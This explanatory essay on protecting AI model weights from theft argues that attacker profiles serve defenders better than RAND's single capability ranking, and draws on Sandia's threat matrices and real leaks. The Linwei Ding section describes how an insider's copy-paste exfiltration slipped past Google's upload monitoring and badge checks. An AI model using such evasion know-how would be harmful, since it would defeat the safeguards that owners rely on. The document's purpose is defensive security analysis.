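# Attacker capability in AI weight security: a single ranking or a profile of attributes

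## How attackers are ranked in AI weight security

AI weight security is the branch of information security that tries to keep thieves from copying the weights of advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires during training and that determine how it responds to any input. To train a model, a developer passes huge amounts of text and other data through a network of simple mathematical operations and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The finished weights are stored in a file, which can be terabytes in size for a leading model. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without its developer.

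People planning how to protect weights usually begin by ranking possible thieves on a single scale, from amateurs to the strongest states. The best-known ranking comes from the American research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attacks into five categories and matches each with a level of protection. A rival view is that attackers differ in several ways (skill, money, patience, access to the target, power over people and buildings, and willingness to risk exposure), and that a single scale hides differences defenders need to see.

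### Why anyone would steal weights

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids training, the expensive part of making a model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It used an estimate that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. To run the stolen model, the thief needs only computers and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of its network, and may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

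The developer's restrictions and monitoring also no longer apply once someone else is running the copy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability", meaning that the holder can run the model, train it further and profit from it without doing any research. The owner cannot get the file back. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked irretrievably by 2024. RAND cited a Meta language model that leaked online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

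American developers' AI models are plainly in demand. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that AI companies based in China were using distillation against US frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Distillation means collecting a model's answers and training a different model on them. It doesn't involve taking the model's weights, so the warning is evidence of a motive to steal weights but not of weight theft itself.

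Commercial self-interest gives developers some reason to guard their weights, but perhaps not enough. Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 RAND report, argues that companies bear only a fraction of the harm a compromised AI system could do, and that a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not puts itself at a disadvantage. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo concludes that the market will not produce as much security as society needs. If so, governments and the public have an interest in knowing what each company is defending against, and they need a way to ask.

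### Threat models and the need for a common scale

Defenders usually specify whom they are defending against with a threat model, a working description of the attackers they expect, what those attackers want, what they can do and how they might get in. Since nobody can defend against everything, a threat model also determines, often by omission, which attackers the defenders will not try to stop.

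RAND accepts that companies should write their own threat models, since much of the relevant detail is confidential, but it worries about them doing so without any shared basis. General security frameworks have moved from fixed levels towards letting each organisation set its own requirements, so organisations can reach very different conclusions about what robust security takes. These differences matter little when a company is risking only its own money.

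AI developers had meanwhile begun to publish policies promising stronger safeguards for more capable models. These policies often defined their steps by the attackers each model should be secure against, which requires ranking attackers. RAND built its scale to provide such a ranking, and people soon used it in arguments. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned to raise its security to RAND's second level for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass casualty event. The scale gave Nevo a much shorter way to object that this level covers professional opportunists but not crime syndicates or insiders (people whose position gives them legitimate access to the organisation).

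### The five operational capacity categories

RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacity (OC) categories, numbered OC1 to OC5. Each category covers operations less capable than, or comparable to, those of a stated number of people working for a stated time on a stated budget. In these definitions, "infrastructure" means the attack tools and systems that an attacker has before the operation begins.

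| Category | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure | Access and state powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | No prior access to the organisation |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal | No prior access |
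| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals; or an insider with much less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million; much less for an insider | Major, for outside groups | No prior access for outside groups; significant access for an insider |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other trades | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast | State resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
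| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, in a similar range of trades, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, built over decades | Access developed over decades, plus state resources as in OC4 |

This scale ranks operations, and an operation's rank depends partly on how much the attacker cares about the target, so the same attacker can appear in more than one row. An experienced hacker who launches untargeted attacks in the hope that one succeeds is running an OC1 operation. A capable group's operation against a low-priority target belongs in OC2. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 for a handful.

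The budgets cover only the specific operation and exclude whatever the attacker already owns, which for a state is a great deal. RAND notes that a state's cost for one more attack is far below the full cost of developing the tools behind it. An OC3 group and an OC4 operation both have $100,000 per person, though the OC4 team has to make it last a year. On this scale, an intelligence agency differs from a criminal syndicate in having more people, skills other than hacking, infrastructure, and powers that only a state can provide.

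RAND describes the boundaries between categories as thresholds along a continuum and treats the category titles as illustrations, with the full definitions taking precedence. But it defines the categories as cumulative, so each one includes all the capacities of those below it. One of the attackers in OC3 is a disgruntled employee, and RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of the research team. An OC4 operation therefore counts as having that person's access as well, although the definition of OC4 doesn't mention a foothold inside the target. Only some intelligence agencies will have recruited such a person, and the cumulative definition leaves open how closely real attackers fit it.

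### From categories of attack to levels of security

RAND uses its ranking of attackers to define five security levels for defences, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a system needs to thwart the OC category of the same number. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateur attempts, SL2 most professional opportunistic efforts, SL3 cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. RAND is more tentative about SL5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

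To decide which security measures each level needs, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, which are techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They range from password guessing to bribery and armed break-in. Experts then judged how feasible each technique was for each OC category. RAND assigned each security measure to the lowest level whose matching attackers could feasibly use the technique it protects against. Eight of the 38 techniques appeared infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a system meant to stop only OC1 to OC3 doesn't need measures against those eight. RAND adjusted the results in further rounds with its experts, partly to provide several layers of defence in case one fails.

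The levels, like the categories, are cumulative. An organisation at SL3 has by definition implemented all the controls of SL1 and SL2. Because attackers' abilities determine the level at which each measure is introduced, the order of the attackers largely determines the order of the defences. If some attackers at OC3 can do things that RAND reserved for OC4, or if some at OC4 lack abilities RAND assumed they had, the mistake also affects which defences a company buys first.

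RAND's judgements draw on interviews with 32 people, including government security specialists, security staff at frontier AI companies and two experts on insider threats. The interviewees largely agreed about the lower levels. Their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that SL3 would already stop every attacker to the view that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, so the top of the scale is a compromise between people who disagreed about fundamentals. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for anyone.

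RAND has kept the categories since. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply them to algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that go into building models. They reproduce the five OC definitions from 2024 and devise a new set of security levels to match. They also assess 44 attack vectors with help from a new group of 20 experts. The experts judged that attackers at every level, including OC1, could feasibly use exposed passwords, exploit misconfigured systems, deceive staff and draw on former employees. These techniques succeed mainly because of failures in the defender's people and processes, so knowing the attacker's rank is of little use to a defender against them. This finding may apply less to model weights, because a file of several terabytes cannot leak in a conversation as an insight can, though a stolen password can be the first step towards stealing either.

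### What goes into the single scale

RAND acknowledges that attackers vary in funding, expertise, workforce size, infrastructure and existing access to the organisation, and writes that "we simplify these factors into a single scale". It argues that matching security requirements to models' growing capabilities requires some notion of increasingly capable attackers. It advises readers with a particular attacker in mind to choose the category that fits best and adapt their defences where the attacker differs from the definition.

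The definitions include more than those five factors. All of them include time, and the top two also include legal cover. An attacker's tolerance for risk is not in any definition and is considered only when experts judge whether an attacker would be willing to use a given technique. For outside attackers, the quantities RAND lists rise together, so an attacker with more people also has more money, more time and better infrastructure. No category describes somebody with $10,000 and several years to spend, or a government that can compel a company to hand over its files but employs mediocre hackers.

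OC3 shows the difficulty of ranking attackers on a single scale. It includes both ten professionals with $1 million and no existing access, and a lone researcher with little money, modest hacking skill and a working login. Neither is clearly stronger. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

This may make no practical difference to a company that has completed SL3, because RAND included the measures against both. The leading developers do not seem to have completed it. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports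 that Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that two kinds of attacker were out of scope for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of attacks on software flaws that nobody has yet found or fixed. On RAND's scale the insiders belong to OC3 and the states to OC4 or OC5. Anthropic's safeguards are therefore meant to stop only some OC3 attackers, and an outsider cannot tell from "at or just below level 3" which OC3 attackers a company can stop.

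The level number also does little to help a company in that position decide what to do next. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues state that they do not prioritise measures within a level and leave that to each organisation. One way to set priorities would be to replace the single level number with an attacker profile, a list of separate values for skill, budget, persistence, patience, access, legal and physical reach, and risk tolerance. Profiles take more work to compile and are harder to put into a public commitment, so they are worth using only if RAND's single number leaves out information that would change what a defender should do.

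## When one attacker outranks another

One attacker may score higher on skill and another on patience. Some pairs still have an obvious order, but others have none until someone decides how much each attribute matters.

### Dominance and incomparability

The table grades three invented attackers from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong) on three attributes.

| Attacker | Skill | Access | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
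| Hobbyist | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Criminal group | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Contractor with a login | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The criminal group is at least as strong as the hobbyist on every attribute and stronger on skill and patience, so it dominates the hobbyist. People who disagree about whether skill matters more than patience will still agree that the criminal group is more capable. The contractor also dominates the hobbyist. The criminal group has more skill than the contractor but less access and patience, so neither dominates the other and the two are incomparable.

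Let attacker A have grades a₁ to a_d on d attributes, and attacker B have grades b₁ to b_d. A dominates B if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every attribute i and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one. This comparison uses only the order of the grades within each attribute, so it does not require deciding how many grades of skill are worth one grade of access.

Dominance produces a partial order, which may leave some pairs of attackers unranked. The order never runs in a circle, because if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. RAND's five OC categories, like any numbered list, form a total order, which ranks every pair.

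A linear extension is a total order made from a partial one by choosing which member of each incomparable pair ranks higher. The three attackers above have two linear extensions. The criminal group comes first in one and the contractor in the other, with the hobbyist last in both. Both rankings are consistent with the table, so choosing between them requires judging how much skill matters compared with access and patience.

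More realistic profiles present the same difficulty. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) profiles people who might misuse AI models whose weights are public. Its examples are a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone, can use a university laboratory and has been planning for months, and a criminal group of five with rented hacking tools, some money and a short time horizon. The graduate has more time and knows more about the relevant field, but the group is ahead on the other four attributes (technical sophistication, organisation, infrastructure and money).

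Zhang judges the graduate and the group broadly similar in overall capability but would test a model differently against each. The main question for the graduate is whether the model helps an expert plan, while for the group it is whether the model supplies missing knowledge. Calling both "moderately capable actors" would hide that difference. Attackers who steal weights are a different population, but a defender who gave two of them the same label could miss a similar difference.

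### The argument against a single ranking

The case against ranking attackers on one scale has four steps:

1. Attackers' attributes vary separately.
2. Different attack paths, meaning complete routes to the weights, require different attributes.
3. So the order of attackers depends on which paths the target's defences leave open.
4. So a defender who follows a fixed ranking may protect against the wrong attackers.

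Whether the criminal group or the contractor is more dangerous depends on the company's defenses. Suppose there are two paths to the company's weights. Breaking in over the internet requires a skill of 4, while copying the file from an internal server requires an access grade of 3 and almost no skill. The criminal group can take only the first path, the contractor can take only the second, and the hobbyist can take neither. If the company hardens its internet-facing systems until a break-in requires a skill of 5, it stops the criminal group but not the contractor. If it instead caps the amount of data that any account can copy, so that the internal path requires a patience of 5, it stops the contractor but not the criminal group.

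No purchase of this kind could put the hobbyist ahead of the criminal group, because the group meets every requirement that the hobbyist meets. For an incomparable pair, such as the group and the contractor, we can always imagine defences that favour either one. If a path's requirements match the group's profile exactly, the group can take it and the contractor cannot, and the reverse holds for a path that matches the contractor's profile. Real defences don't set requirements this precisely, so some reversals that are possible in theory will never happen. The reasoning also assumes that more of an attribute never hurts an attacker. That is roughly true of skill but less true of headcount, since a large team is harder to hide.

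RAND accepts much of the second step. It notes that different kinds of attack can be independent routes to the weights, and that spending more against one kind does not make up for gaps against another. If a company has protected everything except a forgotten copy of the weights, a thief can take that copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a real attack usually chains several techniques, so an attacker needs everything the chain requires. If every open path required only hacking skill, defenders could rank attackers by that skill alone. The argument against a single ranking therefore depends on real paths having different requirements, as well as on attackers having different capabilities.

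A ranking lets defenders reason that if they can stop one attacker, they can stop every attacker below it. This inference is sound only if the higher attacker is at least as capable as the lower ones in every respect. RAND's method partly ensures this. Its categories are cumulative, and when RAND scored how feasible each technique was for a category, it used whichever attacker in that category was best at that technique. The OC3 scores therefore describe a composite attacker with the hacking skill of a crime syndicate and the login of an employee. A company that can stop this composite can stop either of them.

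The company pays for this protection even though the attacker it stops may not exist. The order of work also matters until the company has finished. RAND generally recommends having mature controls for one level before investing in the next, except for organisations that must reach several levels within a few years. If a company's most likely thief is a government with mediocre hackers and legal power over its data centre, a company following the general recommendation would first complete three levels designed for attackers without state powers.

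A single ranking can therefore mislead a defender. How often it does so depends partly on how many real attackers are incomparable.

### How often two attackers can be ranked

Attributes can be independent in two senses. They are conceptually independent if having one does not entail having another, and statistically independent if knowing an attacker's grade on one gives no information about their grade on another. Height and weight are conceptually independent, since a tall person can be light, but not statistically independent, since tall people tend to be heavier.

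The argument against a single ranking starts from the point that an attacker's attributes can vary independently. Zhang mentions a small cell of extremists with little money or infrastructure but a lot of specialist knowledge and time. One plausible case like this is enough to show that an attacker can have knowledge without money, but it doesn't show that this is common. If skill, money, access and patience almost always rose together, a ranking would rarely be wrong.

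Adding independent attributes quickly reduces the share of attacker pairs that can be ranked. Suppose two attackers are drawn at random and graded on d statistically independent attributes, finely enough to rule out ties. The first attacker has a one in two chance of being stronger on each attribute, and so a (1/2)^d chance of being stronger on all of them. The second has the same chance, so the share of pairs in which one attacker outranks the other is 2 × (1/2)^d, or 2^(1−d). That share is one half for two attributes and 1 in 64 for seven.

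*Linear Extensions and Comparable Pairs in Partial Orders* (2016) describes the same model using several independent random rankings of the same items. One item is below another only if every ranking places it there. With each added ranking, it becomes more likely that two rankings order a given pair differently.

Now suppose that every pair of attributes has a correlation of 0.5 and that the grades follow a normal distribution. Let Gᵢ be the gap between the two attackers on attribute i, which is positive when the first attacker is stronger. Apart from their scale, the gaps behave like the differences Wᵢ − W₀, where W₀ to W_d are independent draws from the same normal distribution. Any two of these differences share W₀, which gives them a correlation of 0.5. The first attacker dominates when all the gaps are positive, which happens only when W₀ is the smallest of the d + 1 numbers. Each number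 is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/(d + 1). The second attacker is equally likely to dominate, so the probability that either one does is 2/(d + 1). With seven attributes, one attacker dominates the other in 1 pair in 4.

If the attributes correlate perfectly, an attacker who is ahead on one is ahead on all of them, so every pair of attackers can be ranked. The table also includes an intermediate case, a correlation of 0.8, which has no formula as simple as those for the other cases.

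| Number of attributes | No correlation | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 69% | 100% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 25% | 52% | 100% |

Correlation also affects how much each extra attribute weakens a ranking. If attributes are independent, each additional one halves the share of pairs that have an order. At a correlation of 0.5, halving the share requires roughly doubling the number of attributes. For higher correlations, *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (2020) proves that the chance of n gaps all being positive shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(1−1/ρ), where ρ is the correlation, apart from a factor that changes slowly. At 0.8, doubling a large number of attributes lowers the share by only about a sixth. Someone who believes that attackers' strengths are highly correlated can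 therefore use many attributes and still expect a ranking to work fairly well.

If the attributes are independent, even a short ranking should be hard to build. Pittel (2025), in *On increasing sequences formed by points from a random finite subset*, studied points scattered at random in a t-dimensional cube, comparing them coordinate by coordinate as dominance compares attackers. For n points, the largest set in which every pair can be ranked is almost certain to be no bigger than a constant times n^(1/t). With seven attributes, doubling that limit would take 128 times as many attackers. The largest set in which no pair can be ranked is almost certain to contain at least about (n/e)^(1−1/t) points, where e is roughly 2.718. For 1,000 attackers with seven attributes, this comes to about 160, though that is only a rough estimate because Pittel's result is for large numbers of points.

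These calculations are illustrative and do not measure real attackers, who are not random draws. Some attributes surely correlate more closely than others, and some may correlate negatively, as access and hacking skill would if most people with a login were poor hackers. The calculations also treat a tiny difference the same as a huge one, so an attacker who is far ahead on six attributes and slightly behind on the seventh counts as incomparable, although most defenders would rank that attacker first. The evidence on how closely attributes correlate in practice comes mainly from what states can do that other attackers cannot.

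### Sandia's generic threat matrix

*Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) presents a "generic threat matrix" from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The matrix grades attackers on seven attributes and ranks them in eight levels. It was part of a Department of Energy programme to protect the control systems of power grids and other infrastructure, and it covers both computer and physical attacks.

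Three of the seven attributes describe commitment. Intensity is how determined attackers are and what they will risk, from accepting no bad consequences (low) to accepting death (high). It combines persistence and risk tolerance, which an attacker profile can list separately. Stealth is the ability to keep plans and organisation secret. Time is how long the attackers can spend preparing.

The other four attributes describe resources. Technical personnel is the number of people who build and use the attackers' weapons. Cyber knowledge concerns computers and networks, and kinetic knowledge concerns physical systems and forces. Access is the ability to place a group member inside a restricted system.

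| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical personnel | Cyber knowledge | Kinetic knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Years to decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |
| 2 | High | High | Years to decades | Tens of tens | Medium | High | Medium |
| 3 | High | High | Months to years | Tens of tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | High | Weeks to months | Tens | High | Medium | Medium |
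| 5 | High | Medium | Weeks to months | Tens | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | Ones | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 7 | Medium | Medium | Months to years | Tens | Low | Low | Low |
| 8 | Low | Low | Days to weeks | Ones | Low | Low | Low |

Level 1 is the most dangerous. According to Duggan and colleagues, each level is in general more dangerous than the one numbered after it.

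Eight levels make 28 pairs. In 22 of them, the attacker with the lower level number dominates the other. The remaining six pairs are incomparable.

| Pair | Where the first is stronger | Where the second is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Time, kinetic knowledge | Cyber knowledge |
| 2 and 4 | Intensity, time, personnel, kinetic knowledge | Cyber knowledge |
| 4 and 5 | Stealth, cyber knowledge | Intensity |
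| 4 and 7 | Stealth, cyber knowledge, kinetic knowledge, access | Time |
| 5 and 7 | Intensity, cyber knowledge, kinetic knowledge, access | Time |
| 6 and 7 | Cyber knowledge, kinetic knowledge | Time, personnel |

Some of these reversals could matter to a defender. Level 4 attackers could carry out an attack that required expert hacking and a few months of preparation, but level 2 attackers could not unless they hired help, which the matrix leaves out of its knowledge grades. A power company that had prepared for level 2 and assumed this covered level 4 would be wrong about that attack. Other reversals look less worrying. Level 7 attackers are ahead of level 4 only on time, and their low knowledge and access might keep them from ever reaching a target where time was decisive.

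Sandia's order is a valid linear extension because no level in the matrix dominates a lower-numbered one. The attributes support 18 other orders equally well, including one that puts level 3 first among the middle six, followed by 4 and then 2. In choosing 1 to 8, Sandia added a judgement about which attributes matter most, and it gave no weights that would let a reader check that judgement.

The matrix also contains many more ordered pairs than chance would produce. Its grades allow 3,888 profiles, and if two are drawn at random, the chance that one dominates the other is about 1 in 10. (This is higher than 1 in 64 because attackers often tie when there are only three or four grades.) In Sandia's matrix, 22 of the 28 pairs are ordered. Sandia made levels 1 and 8 the strongest and weakest on every attribute, which raises the share, but 9 of the 15 pairs among the other six levels are also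 ordered. The attributes therefore mostly rise together across the eight profiles. This is weak evidence that they do so in real attackers, because Duggan and colleagues had no quantitative data and relied on professional judgement, informed by published literature and case studies.

### Sandia's claim of independence

Duggan and colleagues intended their attributes to have "no inherent dependencies". They report that another Sandia team, studying attacks on cargo shipments, found the attributes complete and non-overlapping. The independence they claim is conceptual, and a few pages later they list patterns that would make the attributes statistically dependent. Attackers with more technical personnel will "necessarily" have greater intensity, knowledge and access. Lone attackers will have neither high knowledge nor high intensity. Attackers with high knowledge of either kind will have at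 least medium access.

Both claims could be true if the regularities only described how attackers usually are, but one regularity follows from a definition. To score high on knowledge, an attacker must be able to run a training programme and a research and development programme. A lone expert can't do that, so knowledge, as defined, depends partly on the size of the organisation. The matrix is also inconsistent with its own rule about personnel, since level 7 has more people than level 6 but less knowledge of both kinds, and level 2 has more people than level 4 but less cyber knowledge.

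A defender using a profile should be careful with definitions like these. If the skill grade partly measures headcount, the grades for skill and headcount will agree whatever the attackers are like, and a single ranking will look better supported than it is.

### Why Sandia used levels anyway

Sandia used levels mainly to share information about attackers. Much of what the American government knows about capable attackers is secret, and power companies generally cannot read it. An analyst with access to the secret files can match a named group to a level and pass on only the level. The company then learns roughly what such an attacker could do without learning who it is or how the government knows. Levels also reduce the work. Duggan and colleagues thought there were too many attackers to list each one's capabilities and build defences from the list.

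They also wanted to move away from naming types of attacker. Older Sandia models used labels such as "Foreign Intelligence", "Hacker Coalitions" and "Organized Crime", according to Sandia Corporation's *Analyze Risk Associated with the Target Metrics* (2008), a set of training slides for red teams (people who model attacks to test defences). Such labels encourage analysts to assume things about money and motive, whereas defining a level by seven grades at least makes its assumptions explicit.

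None of this depends on the number of levels. *Generic Threat Profiles* (Duggan 2005) presented an earlier version of the matrix, for computer attacks alone, with six categories and "no specific reason" for six. That version also had incomparable pairs. Neither the second category nor the third dominated the fourth, a stealthy, highly skilled group with little money and no physical access. Funding was one of the seven attributes in that version. By 2007 Sandia had made it a "multiplier" that can improve other attributes without changing an attacker's level, partly because the value of money fluctuates.

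Duggan and colleagues expected that some attackers would fit no level exactly and told analysts to choose the most similar one. They spaced neighbouring levels at least three attributes apart so that no attacker would be equally similar to two of them, but this spacing doesn't guarantee that. A team might have tens of people, months to years to prepare, low access and medium grades for everything else. It would differ from level 6 by one grade on time and one on personnel, and from level 7 by one grade on each kind of knowledge. It would be equally close to both levels and dominate both, so either label would understate its capability.

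Sandia's own example of a high-level attacker shows how useful the attributes can be without a ranking. In 2007, floods of internet traffic knocked out the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers. Duggan and colleagues assumed that a single organisation was responsible, and inferred that it had high intensity and stealth, at least medium knowledge and access, and many small groups of technical staff. They concluded only that the attacker might match level 1, 2 or 3. Levels 2 and 3 differ over whether the attacker is expert with computers or with physical systems, so a defender deciding whether to spend on computer security or on guards and fences would have found the list of inferred grades more useful than a choice between those two levels.

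### What the 2012 follow-up changed

Five years later, Sandia revisited the matrix for a Department of Homeland Security programme that assessed the computer security of civilian federal agencies. *Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012) kept all eight levels unchanged and recommended using them alongside other evidence, such as past incident data, attack frequency, features of the target, and attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps that could lead to an attacker's goal.

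The incident data move the method closer to profiles. Mateski and colleagues list questions that an investigator might ask after a break-in and match each group of questions to attributes. The dates when the activity began and when somebody noticed it bear on intensity, stealth and time. Evidence that the attackers altered event logs bears on stealth, cyber knowledge and access. An analyst who works through the list has evidence about separate attributes before choosing any level. Mateski and colleagues also proposed storing these findings in a database, so that the details would still be available for later assessments after the analyst had chosen a level.

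One of their made-up examples is hard to reconcile with the matrix. They imagine ten ways of attacking a system and count how many each level can carry out. Levels 5, 6 and 7 can manage none, but level 8 can manage one. They remark that this "apparent anomaly" can occur, depending on the metrics used. It could not occur if an attack only required minimum grades on Sandia's seven attributes, because levels 5, 6 and 7 all dominate level 8. Either the attack depends on something the seven attributes omit, or having more of some attribute makes the attack harder. In both cases the levels would mislead a defender even when one level dominates the other.

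Mateski and colleagues also compare the matrix with Cyber Prep, a method from MITRE, an American non-profit. Cyber Prep grades attackers separately on capability, intent and targeting, meaning how narrowly and persistently they pursue a particular organisation. Its examples include an attacker with high capability and low intent. Mateski and colleagues concede that Sandia's eight levels contain no such "high-low mixes" and that Cyber Prep allows finer descriptions.

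*Cyber Threat Metrics* still sees an advantage in having few levels. An analyst can look for the closest of eight descriptions without searching a large space of possible attackers, and according to the report, the closest one should be good enough in most cases. It adds that supporters of the matrix could defend it by arguing that capability and intent correlate. If the correlation is strong, the combinations missing from the matrix are rare and leaving them out matters little. The report does not measure the correlation.

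## Access and insiders with little hacking skill

A single ranking poorly describes an attacker who has good access but little skill, such as the insider in RAND's OC3. Access is whatever an attacker can reach inside the target organisation before the attack begins, through a job, a contract or a customer relationship. Organisations grant access to get work done, and most of that work has nothing to do with hacking, so there is little reason to expect people with more access to have more hacking skill. Both weight leaks that RAND cites seem to have begun with someone who had good access and needed little skill.

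### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023 Meta invited academics, officials and members of civil society to apply for access to LLaMA, a family of language models, and let those it approved download the weights. About a week after applications opened, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a link that lets people copy a file from one another's computers. Cox reported in *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that Meta did not deny the leak and acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". Meta sent takedown requests, but it could not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

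The leaker posted as "llamanon" and left in the files a unique identifier meant for tracing leaks, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*. Presumably llamanon had either won Meta's approval, honestly or not, or received the files from someone who had. Neither involves breaking into Meta's systems. Making a torrent is ordinary file-sharing, and an expert thief would probably have removed the identifier.

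The Mistral leak followed a similar course. In late January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The files held an old model in quantised form, with each weight stored in fewer digits to save space. Mistral had also watermarked the copy, which can help identify a leaker afterwards but doesn't prevent copying.

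As far as is publicly known, neither leaker worked for the developer. Meta and Mistral had sent complete copies of the weights to computers they did not control, so the leaks are limited evidence about the risk to a company that keeps its weights on guarded servers and lets customers send only prompts. The files were also small by current standards. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights at two bytes each, or about 130 gigabytes, which a good home connection can upload within a day. The leaks do show that once somebody can read the whole file on a machine that does not restrict copying, stealing it takes about as much skill as sharing a film.

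### Four kinds of access

An outsider who wants weights from a better-guarded company has to find out where they are, get into the network or the building, gain a foothold on a machine that holds them, read them in usable form, and get a copy out. Different kinds of access remove different steps.

| Kind of access | Typical holder | Steps removed | Steps that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to read the weights | Researcher who studies the model's internals | Finding, entry, foothold, reading | Getting the copy out |
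| Account on a machine that processes them | Engineer who maintains the servers | Entry, foothold, often finding | Reading, getting the copy out |
| Presence in the building | Data centre technician or cleaner | Physical entry | Finding the right machine, foothold, reading, getting the copy out |
| Knowledge of where things are | Former employee | Finding | Everything else |

An account on a machine does not necessarily let its holder open every file there. The operating system may restrict the weights to another account, or the machine may store them in encrypted form. Getting past these protections usually requires privilege escalation, which means using a flaw or a careless setting to gain rights the account was not supposed to have. An engineer who has a login but lacks this skill may be unable to read the weights.

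Permission to read the weights removes that obstacle, but it need not include permission to copy them. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require open-ended read access to the full weights. A company can therefore give researchers an interface that runs their experiments on the model and returns only the results. People who work with the weights every day would then still have to defeat the interface to copy the weights.

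A person with physical presence is already past the fences, guards and badge readers, and can reach ports, disks and memory chips that no remote user can touch. Presence alone may be of little use. A cleaner in a hall with thousands of identical servers doesn't know which ones hold the weights and probably could not read them from the hardware. Presence is far more useful to an attacker who also has knowledge and hardware skill.

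Knowledge is the easiest kind of access to pass on. A company can close a departing employee's account and cancel their badge, but the employee will still remember which servers matter. Outsiders can sometimes guess what an insider would know. In April 2026 a small group reached Claude Mythos Preview, a cybersecurity model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users, by guessing its web address on the day Anthropic announced the restricted programme. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group went in through a contractor's environment. They used the model without taking its weights, and Anthropic reported no evidence that its core systems were affected.

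These kinds of access can't be ranked on a single scale either. An engineer who works from home has an account but no physical access, while a technician with a badge may be able to enter the building without having an account. A single grade for "access" would hide this difference, which is the same problem a profile is supposed to solve. A defender who expects the two to use different paths should record their account access and physical access separately.

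### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding committed the best-documented theft by an employee of an AI company. He joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on the data centres that train large models. Google called him a junior employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). His job still authorised him to read confidential material about Google's chips, the software that coordinates them, and the models that run on them.

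On 21 May 2022, Ding began moving that material out. He copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He transferred 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages in about a year, according to government figures reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

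Google generally took care with security. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), lists guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor authentication, limits on who could open the most sensitive documents, and a system that logged transfers to services such as Google Drive. Most of these measures keep out unauthorized people, but Ding was an employee with authorized access, so only the monitoring addressed someone in his position.

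Matt Linton, a Google security engineer, explained at the trial that the monitoring missed Ding because copying and pasting had stripped out details, such as the authors' identifiers and the source folder, that the software used to flag suspicious uploads. The Wire China also reported that the software tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day. Prosecutors presented the copying method as a way round the monitoring, but it may have been partly luck, since Ding had kept work notes in the same app since his first day. If so, he got past a control at one of the world's most capable technology companies without having to understand how it worked.

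Google also compared where employees used their badges with where their laptops connected. Ding had an intern swipe his badge at the office while he was in China raising money for his own start-up. His laptop's internet address should still have revealed that he was abroad, but Google failed to flag the mismatch.

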